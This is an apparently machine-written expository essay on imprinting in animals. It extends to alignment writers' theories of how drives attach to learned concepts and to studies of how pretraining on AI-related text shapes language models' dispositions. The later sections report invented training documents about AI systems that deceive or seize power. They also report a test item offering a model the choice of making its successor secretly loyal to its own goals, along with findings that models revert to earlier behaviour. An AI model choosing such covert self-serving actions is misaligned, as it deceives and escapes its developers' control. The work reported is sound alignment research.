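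During a normal birth, the lamb provides this stimulation by stretching the birth canal. According to Kendrick, signals travel up the spinal cord to the paraventricular nucleus, a tiny part of the hypothalamus. Nerve fibres from there release oxytocin in the brain regions that control maternal behaviour. An epidural anaesthetic or a caesarean blocks this release, which in animals delays or sometimes prevents maternal behaviour.

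The first visible change is in which smells attract the ewe. Keller and Lévy (2012), in *The main but not the accessory olfactory system is involved*, report that amniotic fluid, which covers a newborn lamb, repels ewes throughout pregnancy but strongly attracts them around the time of birth. They approach a model lamb more readily if it is smeared with the fluid. A mother often fails to care properly for a newborn lamb that has been washed, especially if it is her first. This attraction to the fluid brings the ewe close to the lamb, much as a chick's liking for heads and necks brings it close to a hen.

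The ewe then learns the smell of that particular lamb. Researchers recorded from cells in the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to process smells. During pregnancy, the cells they recorded responded to food odours but never to lamb odours. After birth, many responded to lamb odours, and a few responded mainly to the ewe's own lamb. Birth also releases noradrenaline in the bulb, which makes these cells easier to excite. When researchers blocked noradrenaline there, fewer ewes learned to recognise their lambs, but the ewes still cared for them.

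Blocking noradrenaline therefore affects binding without removing the drive. Researchers got the same result when they numbed part of the amygdala, which receives signals from the olfactory bulb, during the first eight hours after the ewes gave birth. The ewes were willing to mother but could not tell their own lamb from a strange one, so they let both suckle. Ewes that have lost their sense of smell also nurse strange lambs.

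The ewe must learn her lamb's scent in quite some detail. Chemists identified 133 volatile compounds in the wool of one breed, mixed synthetic versions to match a lamb's scent, and sprayed them onto a jacket, but the ewe rejected a strange lamb wearing it. *The Effect of Environment and Husbandry Practices on Sheep Welfare* reports that a ewe can also identify her lamb from a distance by sight and sound by about 12 hours after birth.

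People can extend the period, or perhaps reopen it, by hand. *Neurobiology of Maternal Behavior in Nonhuman Mammals* reports that pressing on and stretching a ewe's cervix makes her more likely to accept a strange lamb up to 27.5 hours after she gives birth, when she would normally have been rejecting strangers for most of a day. Her acceptance doesn't prove that she has learned the second lamb's smell, but it shows that the stimulation that starts mothering at birth can also restore her tolerance of strangers.

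An event, rather than the ewe's age, opens this sensitive period, so she can go through it again each time she gives birth. A chick normally goes through its sensitive period only once.

The ewe's bond with her lamb resembles the chick's bond with its mother in function. In both, a broad readiness to respond narrows to one individual at a time when the right one is almost certainly nearby. But the ewe learns as an adult, by smell, using the olfactory bulb and amygdala, while a chick learns its mother's appearance using the IMM. The sheep experiments give no evidence that the two animals inherited a single mechanism. Even the lamb's bond with its mother may form differently from a chick's, since *Mother-young relationships in sheep* links it to the first sucklings, while chicks imprint without food.

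### People who grow up together

Nobody can run a cross-fostering experiment on people, so the evidence for sexual imprinting in humans is indirect. All 17 human studies that Chamberlain and colleagues reviewed compared adults' questionnaire answers about their sexual preferences with their parents' physical features. Kendrick mentions research by David Perrett's group in which people tended to have partners with hair and eye colour similar to their own parents'. People might inherit such preferences instead of learning them, so Perrett's group also began studying adopted children.

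Early contact may also prevent sexual attraction. In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck argued in *The History of Human Marriage* that people who live closely together from early childhood usually feel no sexual interest in one another, whether or not they are related. The sociologist Joseph Shepher later called this "negative imprinting". The comparison with birds is again one of function, because the child doesn't learn whom to court. The effect is closer to that seen in the quail that avoided their siblings as mates than in the finches that courted their foster species, but nobody has shown that it works the same way in humans and quail.

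Shepher's evidence came from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children of similar age grew up together in communal houses. In *Mate Selection Among Second Generation Kibbutz Adolescents and Adults* (1971), he examined 2,769 marriages among people raised this way. Only 14 were between members of the same peer group, and none of those couples had spent all of their first six years together. This is strikingly few, but it should be compared with the number expected by chance, which would also be low because peer groups were small and many young people met a much wider circle during military service.

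Arthur Wolf, an anthropologist, found a better comparison in Taiwan, where some families adopted a young girl and raised her with the son she would later marry. In *Sexual Attraction and Childhood Association* (1995), Wolf reported that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples in which the bride joined her husband's family as an adult. Adopted girls may have had harder childhoods, which could also have damaged their marriages. Wolf responded that the effects were strongest when the girl had arrived before the age of about three. Poor treatment alone can't easily explain that pattern, unless families treated the youngest girls worst.

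The main criticism of the kibbutz evidence is that marriage records don't measure desire. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up in kibbutzim for *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (2009). Few described any aversion to their peers, and many remembered being attracted to some of them. Shor and Simchai thought social pressure within a close-knit group explained the lack of marriages better than an inborn response to being raised together.

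Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel replied with a survey, *Kinship on the Kibbutz* (2012). The longer their respondents had lived with a peer of the opposite sex in childhood, the more disgusted they were by the idea of sex with that person. In both studies, adults looked back on childhood, and the researchers could not control who had grown up with whom. The findings also conflict less than they seem to, because if years of shared childhood gradually reduce attraction, some people will still be attracted to a peer. The interviews are therefore better evidence against a universal aversion than against a weaker tendency.

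## From the 1990s: programs and theories that bind a drive to a learned object

From the 1990s, researchers used simulated chicks to find out which ingredients imprinting needs. A programmer can leave out the drive to follow a parent or add it by hand, whereas nobody can hatch a real chick without it. Writers on AI alignment later asked a related question about imprinting, which is how a drive that exists at birth can become directed at something the brain has not yet learned to represent.

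*A Neural Network Model of Naive Preference and Filial Imprinting* (Hadden, 1997) describes a small network that models both a chick's inborn preference for heads and necks and its learning. The network's "retina" was a six-by-six grid of pixels, and Hadden showed it crude pictures of a box, a cylinder, and a head and neck. Signals from the retina could reach an "approach" unit by two routes. Hadden set the connections on one route in advance so that the head and neck excited the approach unit, then fixed them. Connections on the other route changed with experience, following Hebb's rule.

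Exposing the network to the box increased its preference for the box, and switching on the fixed route increased its preference for the head and neck. When Hadden then trained the network on the box, its preference for the head and neck fell, as it does in chicks. These results are averages over ten networks, and she compared only the direction of each change with the results from chicks. She had also chosen some starting connections by hand so that the three pictures would mostly activate different units, which made it easier for the network to learn to tell them apart.

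The network reproduced the timing of chicks' behavior least well. Its preference for the head and neck appeared at once and then declined, whereas a chick's grows over several hours. Hadden found only preliminary signs of a sensitive period. The model therefore shows that a fixed preference and a learned one can jointly control approach, but it does not show when or why the learned one becomes hard to change.

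### Curiosity in place of a parent drive

Hadden's network started with a preference for something like a hen. Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, gave their simulated animals no such preference. Each agent saw a virtual room through a camera on its head and could move or turn. One of its networks learned to predict how the view would change after each movement, and another learned which movements to make. The agent's reward at each step was

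reward = prediction error − a small cost for moving

Researchers call this kind of reward curiosity, because it draws an agent towards whatever it can't yet predict.

In the imprinting experiment, each agent grew up alone in a white room with one object that moved about at random. It then had a series of choices between that object and another that differed only in colour or only in shape. The agents spent more time near the familiar object than expected by chance, whichever object they had grown up with.

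The reward for unpredictability led the agents to approach the moving object, because it was the hardest thing to predict in a bare white room. The researchers then switched off all learning before the test, so the agents kept approaching the object even though it was now familiar. Lee and colleagues point out that this preference for the familiar depends on learning having stopped, since agents that kept learning would go on looking for unpredictable things. The agents had no mechanism of their own for stopping learning.

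Similar agents raised in groups of ten came to cluster, while agents raised without company largely ignored the others when they met. Agents with a very weak curiosity reward did not cluster either. In a later workshop paper, *Imprinting in Autonomous Artificial Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2023) concluded that general learning mechanisms of this kind are enough for artificial agents to learn core social behaviours rapidly.

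A direct comparison with chicks was less encouraging. Pak, Lee and colleagues built virtual copies of the chambers that Justin Wood used in a chick experiment published in 2013, and reported the results in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023). Wood's chicks had hatched in darkness and spent a week in a chamber where the only object was a shape on a screen, rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. Pak and colleagues trained 312 agents in the virtual chambers with three versions of the curiosity reward, then froze their networks.

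In the first test, the subjects chose between the familiar object and a blank screen. In the second, they chose between the familiar object and an unfamiliar one of the same size and colour. The familiar object was shown from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new. The unfamiliar object was always shown from the viewpoint the subjects had grown up with, so it usually matched what they had seen more closely, pixel by pixel, than the familiar object did.

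| | Chicks | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Average time near the familiar object rather than a blank screen | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted, judged by that test | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object across new views | 87% | 5% |

In the second test, 21% of the machines preferred the unfamiliar object, so they had learned a particular view instead of an object. The first test was easier, because a subject attracted to anything other than a blank wall would pass it. Even so, its results depended on how the researchers defined curiosity. Machines rewarded for failing to predict the next view spent 67% of their time near the object, while those rewarded for seeing something unlike their earlier views spent 50%, which is chance.

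The agents also differed far more from one another than the chicks did, although only their random starting connections and individual experiences varied. Pak and colleagues suspect that the main problem lies in memory, decision-making and action rather than vision, because earlier work had found that visual networks like the agents' can learn to recognise objects across views in the same chambers. The agents were small and used standard learning methods, so a better design might do much better.

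These experiments show that a general reward for learning, followed by an end to learning, can sometimes produce a lasting preference for an early object without a built-in drive towards parents. They don't show that chicks work this way. A newly hatched chick is already searching before it has seen anything, and it can come to prefer the familiar while it is still learning. Curiosity might explain why Jackson and Bateson's chicks at first worked to see a new colour, but not why they later chose the familiar one, since a curious agent finds an object less rewarding as it becomes more predictable. Real chicks also imprint reliably, which suggests that they inherit something more specific than a general reward for learning.

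### The problem that alignment writers take from imprinting

Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, uses imprinting as a small example of a larger puzzle. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes (2022) divides the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, learns its picture of the world from scratch. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies drives and rewards, and genes largely specify its circuits.

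A gosling's genes could build a circuit that rewards it for being near its mother. But the pattern of brain activity that represents the mother forms only after hatching and depends on what the gosling sees, so the genes can't connect the circuit to that pattern in advance. Byrnes gives a human example in which an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies he is stupid. His concepts of Rita and of politics are learned, yet the remark has to affect an inborn desire to be admired.

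Byrnes calls this a version of the symbol grounding problem, a term that an essay in the magazine Asterisk traces to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. To learn the connection, the brain would need a signal that marks when the connection is right, and the source of that signal would also need explaining. Byrnes admits that the puzzle might instead be a reason to reject his premise that the cortex learns from scratch. The inborn preference that draws chicks to a stuffed fowl gives some support to this objection. But that preference covers only a general outline, and chicks also become attached to red boxes and individual hens, which their genes could not have specified.

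AI developers face a similar difficulty. They might want a system to care about people's welfare, but they choose the training signals before any pattern in the network stands for people or welfare. In animals, evolution seems to have produced a way for a fixed drive to attach to the right learned concept most of the time, and Byrnes hopes that engineers can learn from it. Asterisk's essay, which is sympathetic to him, adds that developers build language models without a separate steering part of this kind. If such models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, the essay argues, his theory of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

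### Byrnes's proposal, step by step

Byrnes suggests that filial imprinting in geese could work as follows:

1. The gosling hatches with a crude detector in the optic tectum, a visual area that belongs to the inborn part of the brain. The detector responds to anything roughly like a mother, and its standards are low enough for a boot or a box to pass.
2. The learned part of the brain sends its signals to a separate circuit that predicts whether the mother is in view. Byrnes calls such a predictor a Thought Assessor. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, the detector supplies the predictor with a teaching signal whenever it responds to something. The predictor adjusts its connections until the signals it is receiving at that moment produce a high score.
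3. After 16 hours the updating stops permanently. Whatever the gosling sees from then on, the predictor receives an error signal of zero, so its connections stay as they are.
4. The predictor's output travels along a pathway that the genes did specify, back to the inborn part of the brain. There it drives a reward for being close to the object and looking at it, and also for planning to get closer.

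The genes only have to build a rough detector, a predictor that can learn, and fixed pathways to and from the predictor. They don't have to find the learned representation. The predictor receives many signals at first and keeps those that help it match the detector. It can then respond to features that the detector can't pick out, such as the markings of one goose.

Byrnes calls the sketch plausible but says he hasn't "read the literature deeply enough to know if it's correct". He meant it mainly as practice in thinking about such mechanisms. When a reader compared it with the bonds between people, he replied that he was speculating only about geese and that, for all he knew, imprinting in geese and human bonds had nothing in common.

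Some of the steps have independent support. In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published a computer model of how infants might learn to recognise hands. As Asterisk describes it, the model starts with a simple detector for events in which one thing makes another move, and labels the likely cause as a hand. After learning what hands look like, it can use them to work out where people are looking, assuming that people tend to look towards hands. This shows that a crude signal can train a much better detector, at least in a program.

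Young songbirds provide evidence for the last step, in which a learned pattern controls a reward. They memorise an adult's song, then practise it thousands of times, and their dopamine neurons respond according to how close each note comes to the memorised one. The genes can't have specified that memory in detail, because it depends on which adult the bird heard. This doesn't show that goslings have the kind of predictor Byrnes describes, and Asterisk's essay calls his wider theory "far from validated in its details".

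### Cannell's proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed a similar idea that he calls proxy matching. In his account, an inborn circuit serves as a proxy, or rough stand-in, for a concept the bird has yet to learn. A simple mother detector only needs to be accurate enough to locate the much better representation of the mother that forms in the learned part of the brain. That representation then takes over the detector's job. Cannell regards imprinting as one case of a general process by which evolution gives animals goals that depend on learned concepts.

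He thinks the process works reasonably well only when an animal grows up in normal surroundings. On this view, we should expect failures such as a gosling following a boot, because the detector evolved when such objects were rarely found near nests.

Byrnes and Cannell discussed their ideas at length and mostly agreed, but they differ on how much a system can learn from a crude detector. Cannell compares the problem to training a program to recognise cats using pictures labelled by a poor cat detector, when only a fifth of the pictures show cats. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 pictures and the detector is right 80% of the time. It correctly labels 160 of the 200 cats but also labels 160 of the other 800 pictures as cats, so half of the pictures labelled as cats show something else.

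Cannell therefore thinks the learner needs a second source of information, the brain's general model of the world. That model has already grouped cats together because they resemble one another, so the learner can look for the natural group that best fits the faulty labels. It could then reject a stuffed dog that fooled the original detector, even if it had never seen one before. Byrnes's sketch doesn't include this second source. A gosling beside its mother may not need it, because nearly everything the detector picks out will be the right bird.

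They also differ on what happens to the crude detector. Cannell argues that it has to lose its influence as the animal grows up, since the learned representation should be better in every way. Byrnes treats this as optional and suggests that the detector might keep helping, for instance by noticing when the mother moves away. The experiments on chicks favour Byrnes, at least for the first few days of life. A chick's inborn preference for a fowl grows stronger during the second day and can draw it away from a box it has already imprinted on.

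A smaller disagreement concerns where the detector sits. Cannell wondered why it couldn't be in the amygdala, beside the predictor. Byrnes replied that visual signals reach the amygdala only after passing through partly random connections. A learning circuit can work out from experience what each input means, but an inborn circuit needs those meanings to be fixed in advance.

### A frozen predictor on changing features

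A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that the predictor gets its signals from a part of the brain that keeps learning. If those signals come to mean something different, a predictor that has permanently stopped learning will misread them.

An invented example with two features shows how. Suppose the predictor's score is

score = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2

and both weights start at 0.5. While the window is open, the mother produces the pattern (1, 0), meaning that feature 1 is fully active and feature 2 is silent. A nearby hedge produces (0, 1). The teaching signal is 1 for the mother and 0 for the hedge, and each look closes half the gap between the score and the signal. After three looks at each, w₁ has risen from 0.5 to 0.94 and w₂ has fallen to 0.06. The predictor gives the mother 0.94 and the hedge 0.06, and then its weights freeze.

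The rest of the brain keeps learning and reorganises its features, perhaps because a different arrangement helps it recognise more things. The mother now produces (0.2, 0.9) and the hedge (0.8, 0.1).

| | Pattern at the freeze | Score | Later pattern | Score from the frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | (1, 0) | 0.94 | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.24 |
| Hedge | (0, 1) | 0.06 | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.76 |

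The gosling would now leave its mother for the hedge, although neither has changed in appearance. The brain still holds the information needed to tell them apart, and weights of about −0.14 and 1.14 would again give the mother a score of 1 and the hedge a score of 0. But the predictor can't reach those weights without a new teaching signal.

This may never matter for a gosling if its visual features settle early. The reader was more worried about an AI system that learns quickly, where a predictor trained to recognise something like kindness might gradually stop recognising it as the system's concepts developed.

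The most direct remedy is to let the predictor keep learning. The reader suggested that after recognising its mother by sight, a duckling could learn her voice and smell, which would help it find her if one kind of signal became unreliable. Byrnes doubted that continued learning could solve the whole problem, because no independent signal identifies the right object after the window closes. He considered a rule in which the predictor updates itself to be fully confident whenever it is more than 95% confident that the duckling is seeing its mother. This might keep the predictor responding to her, or it might lead it to respond to meaningless patterns.

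In the example, the result depends on how fast the features change. If they changed in small steps, and the predictor had learned well enough for the mother to start above the threshold, she could keep scoring above it while the weights adjusted to her new features. But the change in the table is sudden. With a threshold of 0.95, neither object qualifies for an update, and with a threshold of 0.7, only the hedge does, so the rule would make the mistake permanent.

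Byrnes also suggested that the problem may be minor, because brains seem less prone than artificial networks to overwriting earlier learning when they learn something new. Or the mechanism might stop operating, and an adolescent goose would then stay with other geese because they are familiar. Another reader thought that a chick would never need to update its predictor, since a mother goose looks much the same all her life. That doesn't answer the objection, whose example already assumes that the mother's appearance never changes.

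Changes in the underlying features may matter less in Cannell's version, if the drive attaches to a whole concept and the brain keeps that concept up to date. But the concept would have to keep its place in the network, or the drive would be attached to whatever replaced it.

Recordings suggest that chicks face this difficulty too. Individual cells in the IMM start or stop responding to the imprinting object in the hours after training, so a predictor that took input from those cells and stopped learning when training ended would soon receive a different pattern. Yet chicks can still recognise their object the next day. Either whatever reads the memory keeps adjusting, or it relies on a feature of the activity that stays constant while individual cells change.

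### The sketch against the experiments

Byrnes's window of 13 to 16 hours is the easiest part of his sketch to correct, because a longer window would leave the rest unchanged. His window resembles the peak Hess found in ducklings, but Aoki's chicks learned best at 30 hours, the oldest age tested, and chicks kept in darkness could still imprint on the third day.

The permanent stop fits the evidence badly, because the chicks in the ball experiments switched from one ball to the other. If the predictor had stopped learning permanently after the first ball, it could never have given the second a high score.

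One could still hold that the predictor stops learning by supposing that later attachments use another mechanism, as Byrnes did for the adolescent goose. The frozen predictor would then still favour the first ball, and something else would have to outweigh it for as long as the second preference lasted. This would explain why the first preference came back when Cherfas and Scott isolated their chicks for three days. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that, in imprinted chicks that went to live with other chicks, the left IMM, which seems to hold the first memory, came to respond less to the original object.

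In Byrnes's sketch, learning also stops at a fixed age, whatever the gosling has or hasn't seen. In chicks raised with a hen, it probably stops mainly because they have already learned her. The dark-reared chicks that failed to imprint on day 4 give Byrnes some support, but an injection of thyroid hormone restored their ability to imprint, so the stop was not permanent. Chicks that had imprinted on day 1 could learn a second object on day 4, contrary to the sketch's prediction.

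Updating can also pause and resume. When a songbird switches from practising alone to singing to a potential mate, its brain suppresses the error signals that normally correct its song. The learned song stays fixed during the performance, but the bird can go back to practising afterwards.

The crude detector's role in the sketch also needs to change. The predictor learns about an object only when the detector responds to it. But real chicks learn the patterns on the walls of their pens, which a mother detector should not respond to, and they learn about a red box even after they have developed a preference for the fowl. The detector could therefore guide what a chick approaches, but not determine what it learns about.

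Another sketch in Byrnes's post, about young children's fear of strangers, fits the chicks better in this respect. An inborn circuit detects that an adult is present and by default produces fear, unless the child's learned predictors already predict safety with that person. If a stranger stays and nothing bad happens, the predictors learn to predict safety, and the next meeting is less frightening. The learning never stops in this sketch, but the child's initial response changes. Much like the child, a chick shut in with a strange ball avoids it at first and becomes attached to it after spending days with it unharmed.

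Experiments support several parts of the imprinting sketch. The lesion experiments on chicks and the noradrenaline experiments on ewes suggest that learned information is stored separately from the drive. The experiments with electrical pulses showed that a pattern of activity in the IMM can also control approach directly. The chicks' pedal-pressing suggests that seeing a suitable object is rewarding in itself. But these chicks had not yet imprinted, so their behaviour shows a reward for seeing conspicuous things, not one that depends on a learned mother.

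Sexual imprinting supports the idea that a representation can be learned before its drive becomes active, but not the idea that the predictor freezes when early learning ends. In some of Bischof and Clayton's male zebra finches, the first female a male courted redirected his preference, which could not have happened if his predictor had frozen at about day 40.

A different kind of model can reproduce both the closing of the sensitive period and the later reversals. In O'Reilly and Johnson's 1994 network, connections strengthen by Hebb's rule and units stay active briefly after an object disappears. McCabe reports that the model's sensitive period ends once learning has progressed far enough. Exposure to a second object then partly reverses the first preference, though the network still shows some recognition of the first object. All of this happens without a signal that switches learning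 off. Bateson's competitive exclusion model, in which unused links weaken, produces a similar pattern.

Replacing Byrnes's frozen predictor with one of this kind would bring his sketch much closer to the biology. It might also ease the problem of changing features, because connections that still adjust could follow a slowly shifting representation. But the bond would be less secure. A predictor that keeps learning what its object looks like can also learn to respond to another object after enough time with it, as the chicks did with the second ball.

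## From 2018 to 2026: when dispositions attach in the training of neural networks

Researchers can do with networks what they can't do with birds, which is to train near-identical copies that differ only in when they met a particular piece of information. The experiments on chicks suggest how to use this. Give the same text to one model early in training and to another late, put both through the same further training, and compare how much of the text's effect remains. That takes two measurements:

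immediate effect = rate without the text − rate with it

retained effect = the same difference after further training

Suppose a model that has never seen the text gives harmful advice in 40% of tests, a model that saw it early does so in 20%, and a model that saw it late does so in 10%. After the same further training, the three rates are 30%, 18% and 25%. The early text's effect has fallen from 20 percentage points to 12, so 60% of it remains, while the late text's effect has fallen from 30 points to 5, so 17% remains. An experimenter who tested the models only before the further training would have thought the late text more effective. Similarly, chicks that had spent 15 minutes with a box behaved like chicks that had spent 60 minutes with it until they met another object. The comparison between the models is fair only if both see the same amount of text, and even then the late model has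 seen it more recently.

Rates like these measure dispositions. Showing that a system has a goal takes more evidence, because a system with a goal should keep pursuing it when circumstances change and find another route when the usual one is blocked. A chick that walked around a barrier to reach its box would give some evidence of a goal. A model that picks the harmless answer to 90% of multiple-choice questions gives much less, since it may have learned only what the right answers look like.

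### Whether a window closes

Networks can lose some of their ability to learn. In 2018 Alessandro Achille and colleagues reported critical periods in image-recognition networks. Blurring the pictures early in training did damage that later training on sharp pictures didn't repair. Learning itself might have this effect, according to older work on small networks. As training moves the units' activity from the middle of its range towards the extremes, the same error changes the connections less.

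People find a second language harder to learn after childhood, and adults who emigrate don't usually forget their first. Researchers disagree about whether maturation or learning causes these effects, much as Hess and Bateson disagreed about chicks. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2025), Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues tested whether the effects are an inevitable result of learning. A language model doesn't mature, so if it showed the same effects, learning alone could produce them.

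The researchers trained models from scratch on pairs of languages such as German and English. Some models received both languages from the beginning, while others received only the first language for half of their training and only the second for the rest. The total amount of each language was the same. Models that learned the languages one after the other did at least as well in the second language as those that learned both together. They also forgot the first language once training on it stopped, no matter how thoroughly they had learned it.

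Constantinescu and colleagues could produce both human effects by reducing the models' plasticity, that is, how easily training changes their connections. They used a method called elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty when training moves a connection weight that mattered for the first language:

loss = error on the second language + (λ ÷ 2) × sum of [importance × (weight − old weight)²]

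Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps weights that mattered a lot for German close to their old values, while those that mattered little can change freely. With the penalty, the models had more trouble with a late second language and kept more of their first.

This refutes the strong claim that any successful learner must go through a critical period. As the researchers say themselves, it is only weak evidence that maturation causes the human critical period. It also concerns knowledge of a language rather than a disposition. Unlike a chick, which can avoid strange objects, a model in pretraining processes whatever text its developers supply. In that respect it is like the chicks that were shut in with a second ball, whose preference did change.

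Networks also do not always forget what they learned earlier. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) reviews studies of continued pretraining and concludes that forgetting depends on the kind of training. Some studies found substantial losses, while others found that predicting more text preserved earlier knowledge better than training on labelled examples.

Jacob Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer pretraining can make language models harder to fine-tune. A model can be hard to fine-tune because it no longer learns new things easily or because it forgets what it already knew as it learns them. Only the first resembles the end of a sensitive period. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, cite Springer's work as evidence about how brittle or persistent a model's abilities are, which is closer to the second.

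### Text about AI and the behaviour of AI

Developers mostly try to shape a model's dispositions in post-training. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues made one of the early attempts to start sooner, by building human preferences into pretraining. Their models, which had about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), produced less toxic text than models that had been fine-tuned instead, as Sam, Goyal and colleagues report in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026).

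The most detailed study so far, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), examines whether models learn how to behave from what they read about AI. Pretraining text contains a lot of fiction and safety research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained to predict such text and then told it is an AI assistant might predict that it will behave the same way. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

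The researchers compared four main versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They pretrained each version on 500 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) and midtrained it on another 50 billion. One version got ordinary text. For another, they removed nearly all text about AI, which meant discarding 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and filled the gaps by repeating other documents. The other two got ordinary text plus invented documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems in these documents behaved well for one version and badly for the other.

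The invented documents included news stories, research papers, lectures and film plots. Each described an AI system in a high-stakes situation and explained why it chose one action over the other.

To measure the result, the researchers had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, write 4,174 questions that each offered a good and a bad action. In one, the model being tested is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the tested model's own goals. The researchers put each question in eight formats and reversed the order of the answers in half of them, because small models tend to pick the first option.

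Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts on AI safety, and the invented documents covered the same situations. On these, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing text about AI lowered this to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%.

The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook that the researchers had not used for the documents. The rates on these were 40% with ordinary text, 22% with AI text removed and 6% with good examples added. With bad examples added, the rate stayed at 40%.

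### What post-training left in place

All the models then had the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations, roughly 5% to 7% of them about safety, and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Tice and colleagues also trained versions in which the invented documents appeared only late, either during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens after it. The table shows how often the models made bad choices on the questions drawn from articles. The post-trained models received no special instructions.

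| Documents about AI added | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% |
| None, with most AI text removed | 31% | 31% |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good behaviour, midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Good behaviour, extra billion tokens | 1% | 15% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad behaviour, midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Bad behaviour, extra billion tokens | 74% | 46% |

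Good examples had the largest immediate effect when they came last, but lost much of it in post-training. Those spread throughout training reduced bad choices by 36 points before post-training and 22 points after, keeping 61% of their effect. The midtraining documents kept 28%, and those in the extra billion tokens kept 45%. Telling the post-trained models that they were AI assistants raised these figures to 81% for examples spread throughout training, 54% for midtraining and 61% for the extra billion tokens.

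This result doesn't show that earlier text generally has a more durable effect, because the amounts were unequal. The documents spread throughout training came to about 5.5 billion tokens, against 500 million in each of the late versions. Between the two late versions, which saw equal amounts, the effect lasted better in the later one. The study's practical conclusion is that developers can get most of the benefit by adding a modest amount of text to a model that already exists.

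Surprisingly, models trained on bad examples throughout pretraining made fewer bad choices after post-training than models trained on none (27% against 35%), while those trained on them late behaved worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, pretraining gave the model a clear representation of bad behaviour, and post-training changed how the model used it. But in the models trained on bad examples throughout, the bad-choice rate had already fallen early in midtraining, while the training data still included bad examples, and the researchers could not explain why.

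### Whether the old disposition returns

Post-training might only hide a disposition. Further training could then bring it back, as isolation brought back the chicks' preference for their first ball. Ji and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models tend to revert to behaviour they learned in pretraining, an effect called alignment elasticity.

An earlier draft of the alignment pretraining study seemed to confirm this. After about 120 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning, models trained on ordinary text or on bad examples moved back towards the rates they had before post-training. The researchers withdrew this finding when a longer run did not reproduce it. In the current version, they fine-tuned the models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and each model stayed close to its rate at the end of post-training.

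This negative result is useful because a hidden preference for bad actions had plenty of opportunity to reappear. But the test may have been mild, since the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in midtraining, and familiar material may disturb a network less than new material. Several studies cited by Tice and colleagues have found that benign fine-tuning does sometimes weaken safety training.

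### How much weight the study can bear

The main doubt is whether the effect depends on how similar the documents are to the test questions. Good examples worked best when they closely resembled the test, and stories that put friendly AI characters into classic novels improved behaviour much less. The researchers accept that similarity may explain the difference. The textbook questions reduce this worry but don't remove it, because a textbook on AI safety covers many of the same dangers as the articles.

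The starting rate of 45% is also hard to interpret. Someone choosing between two answers at random would pick the bad one half the time, so the model trained on ordinary text may have had hardly any disposition. If so, the good examples taught the model how to answer and didn't have to overcome a strong tendency. However, models that the researchers made misaligned by a different method, described below, also chose many more bad actions, which is some evidence that the questions measure more than test-taking.

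Each version of the model was trained only once, at a cost of roughly $35,000, so the error bars show variation between question formats, not between training runs. A second run might not reproduce the odd results with bad examples. The models are also far smaller than current commercial systems, and their post-training included none of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that developers now use extensively. The safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with users asking for dangerous help, not with AI systems seizing power, which may be why the rate of bad choices rose slightly in the model trained on good examples throughout.

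### Starting at different times

Sam and colleagues varied the timing more directly. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety material at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or not at all. Until then, the models saw only text judged safe. The safety material included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and a tag that marked unsafe text.

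The tag allows a second way of generating replies. Normally, a program builds a reply by repeatedly picking one of the most likely next tokens. A method called SafeBeam instead develops ten possible replies in parallel and drops those in which the model is most likely to produce the tag next. The table shows which starting point led to the fewest harmful replies.

| When tested | Ordinary replies | With SafeBeam |
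|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | Start |
| After training as an assistant | 20% or 60% | Start |
| After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | Start |

The differences were clearest after the fine-tuning on mathematics, so testing for lasting effects was more informative than testing immediately. With ordinary replies, a short delay in introducing safety material helped. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to form stable concepts before safety training can build on them, and that safety material given too early might interfere with basic learning. Their tests of ability give the second suggestion little support. Models given safety material from the start averaged 37.2% on seven benchmarks, slightly more than the 35.6% for those that began it at 60%.

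The models that started earlier also saw more safety material in total, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. If only quantity mattered, starting immediately should have been best throughout, and it wasn't. But more material may still have helped while an early start hurt.

The results agree with the alignment pretraining study on one point. Straight after pretraining, the models that had seen only safe text were the least safe. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) offers the explanation that a model can combine harmless material into harmful behaviour. It proposes adding reflections on safety to pretraining and tests the resulting models against both harmless and malicious fine-tuning. It compares them with models that had standard pretraining, so it tests whether such reflections help, not when they should begin.

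### The same amount, early or late

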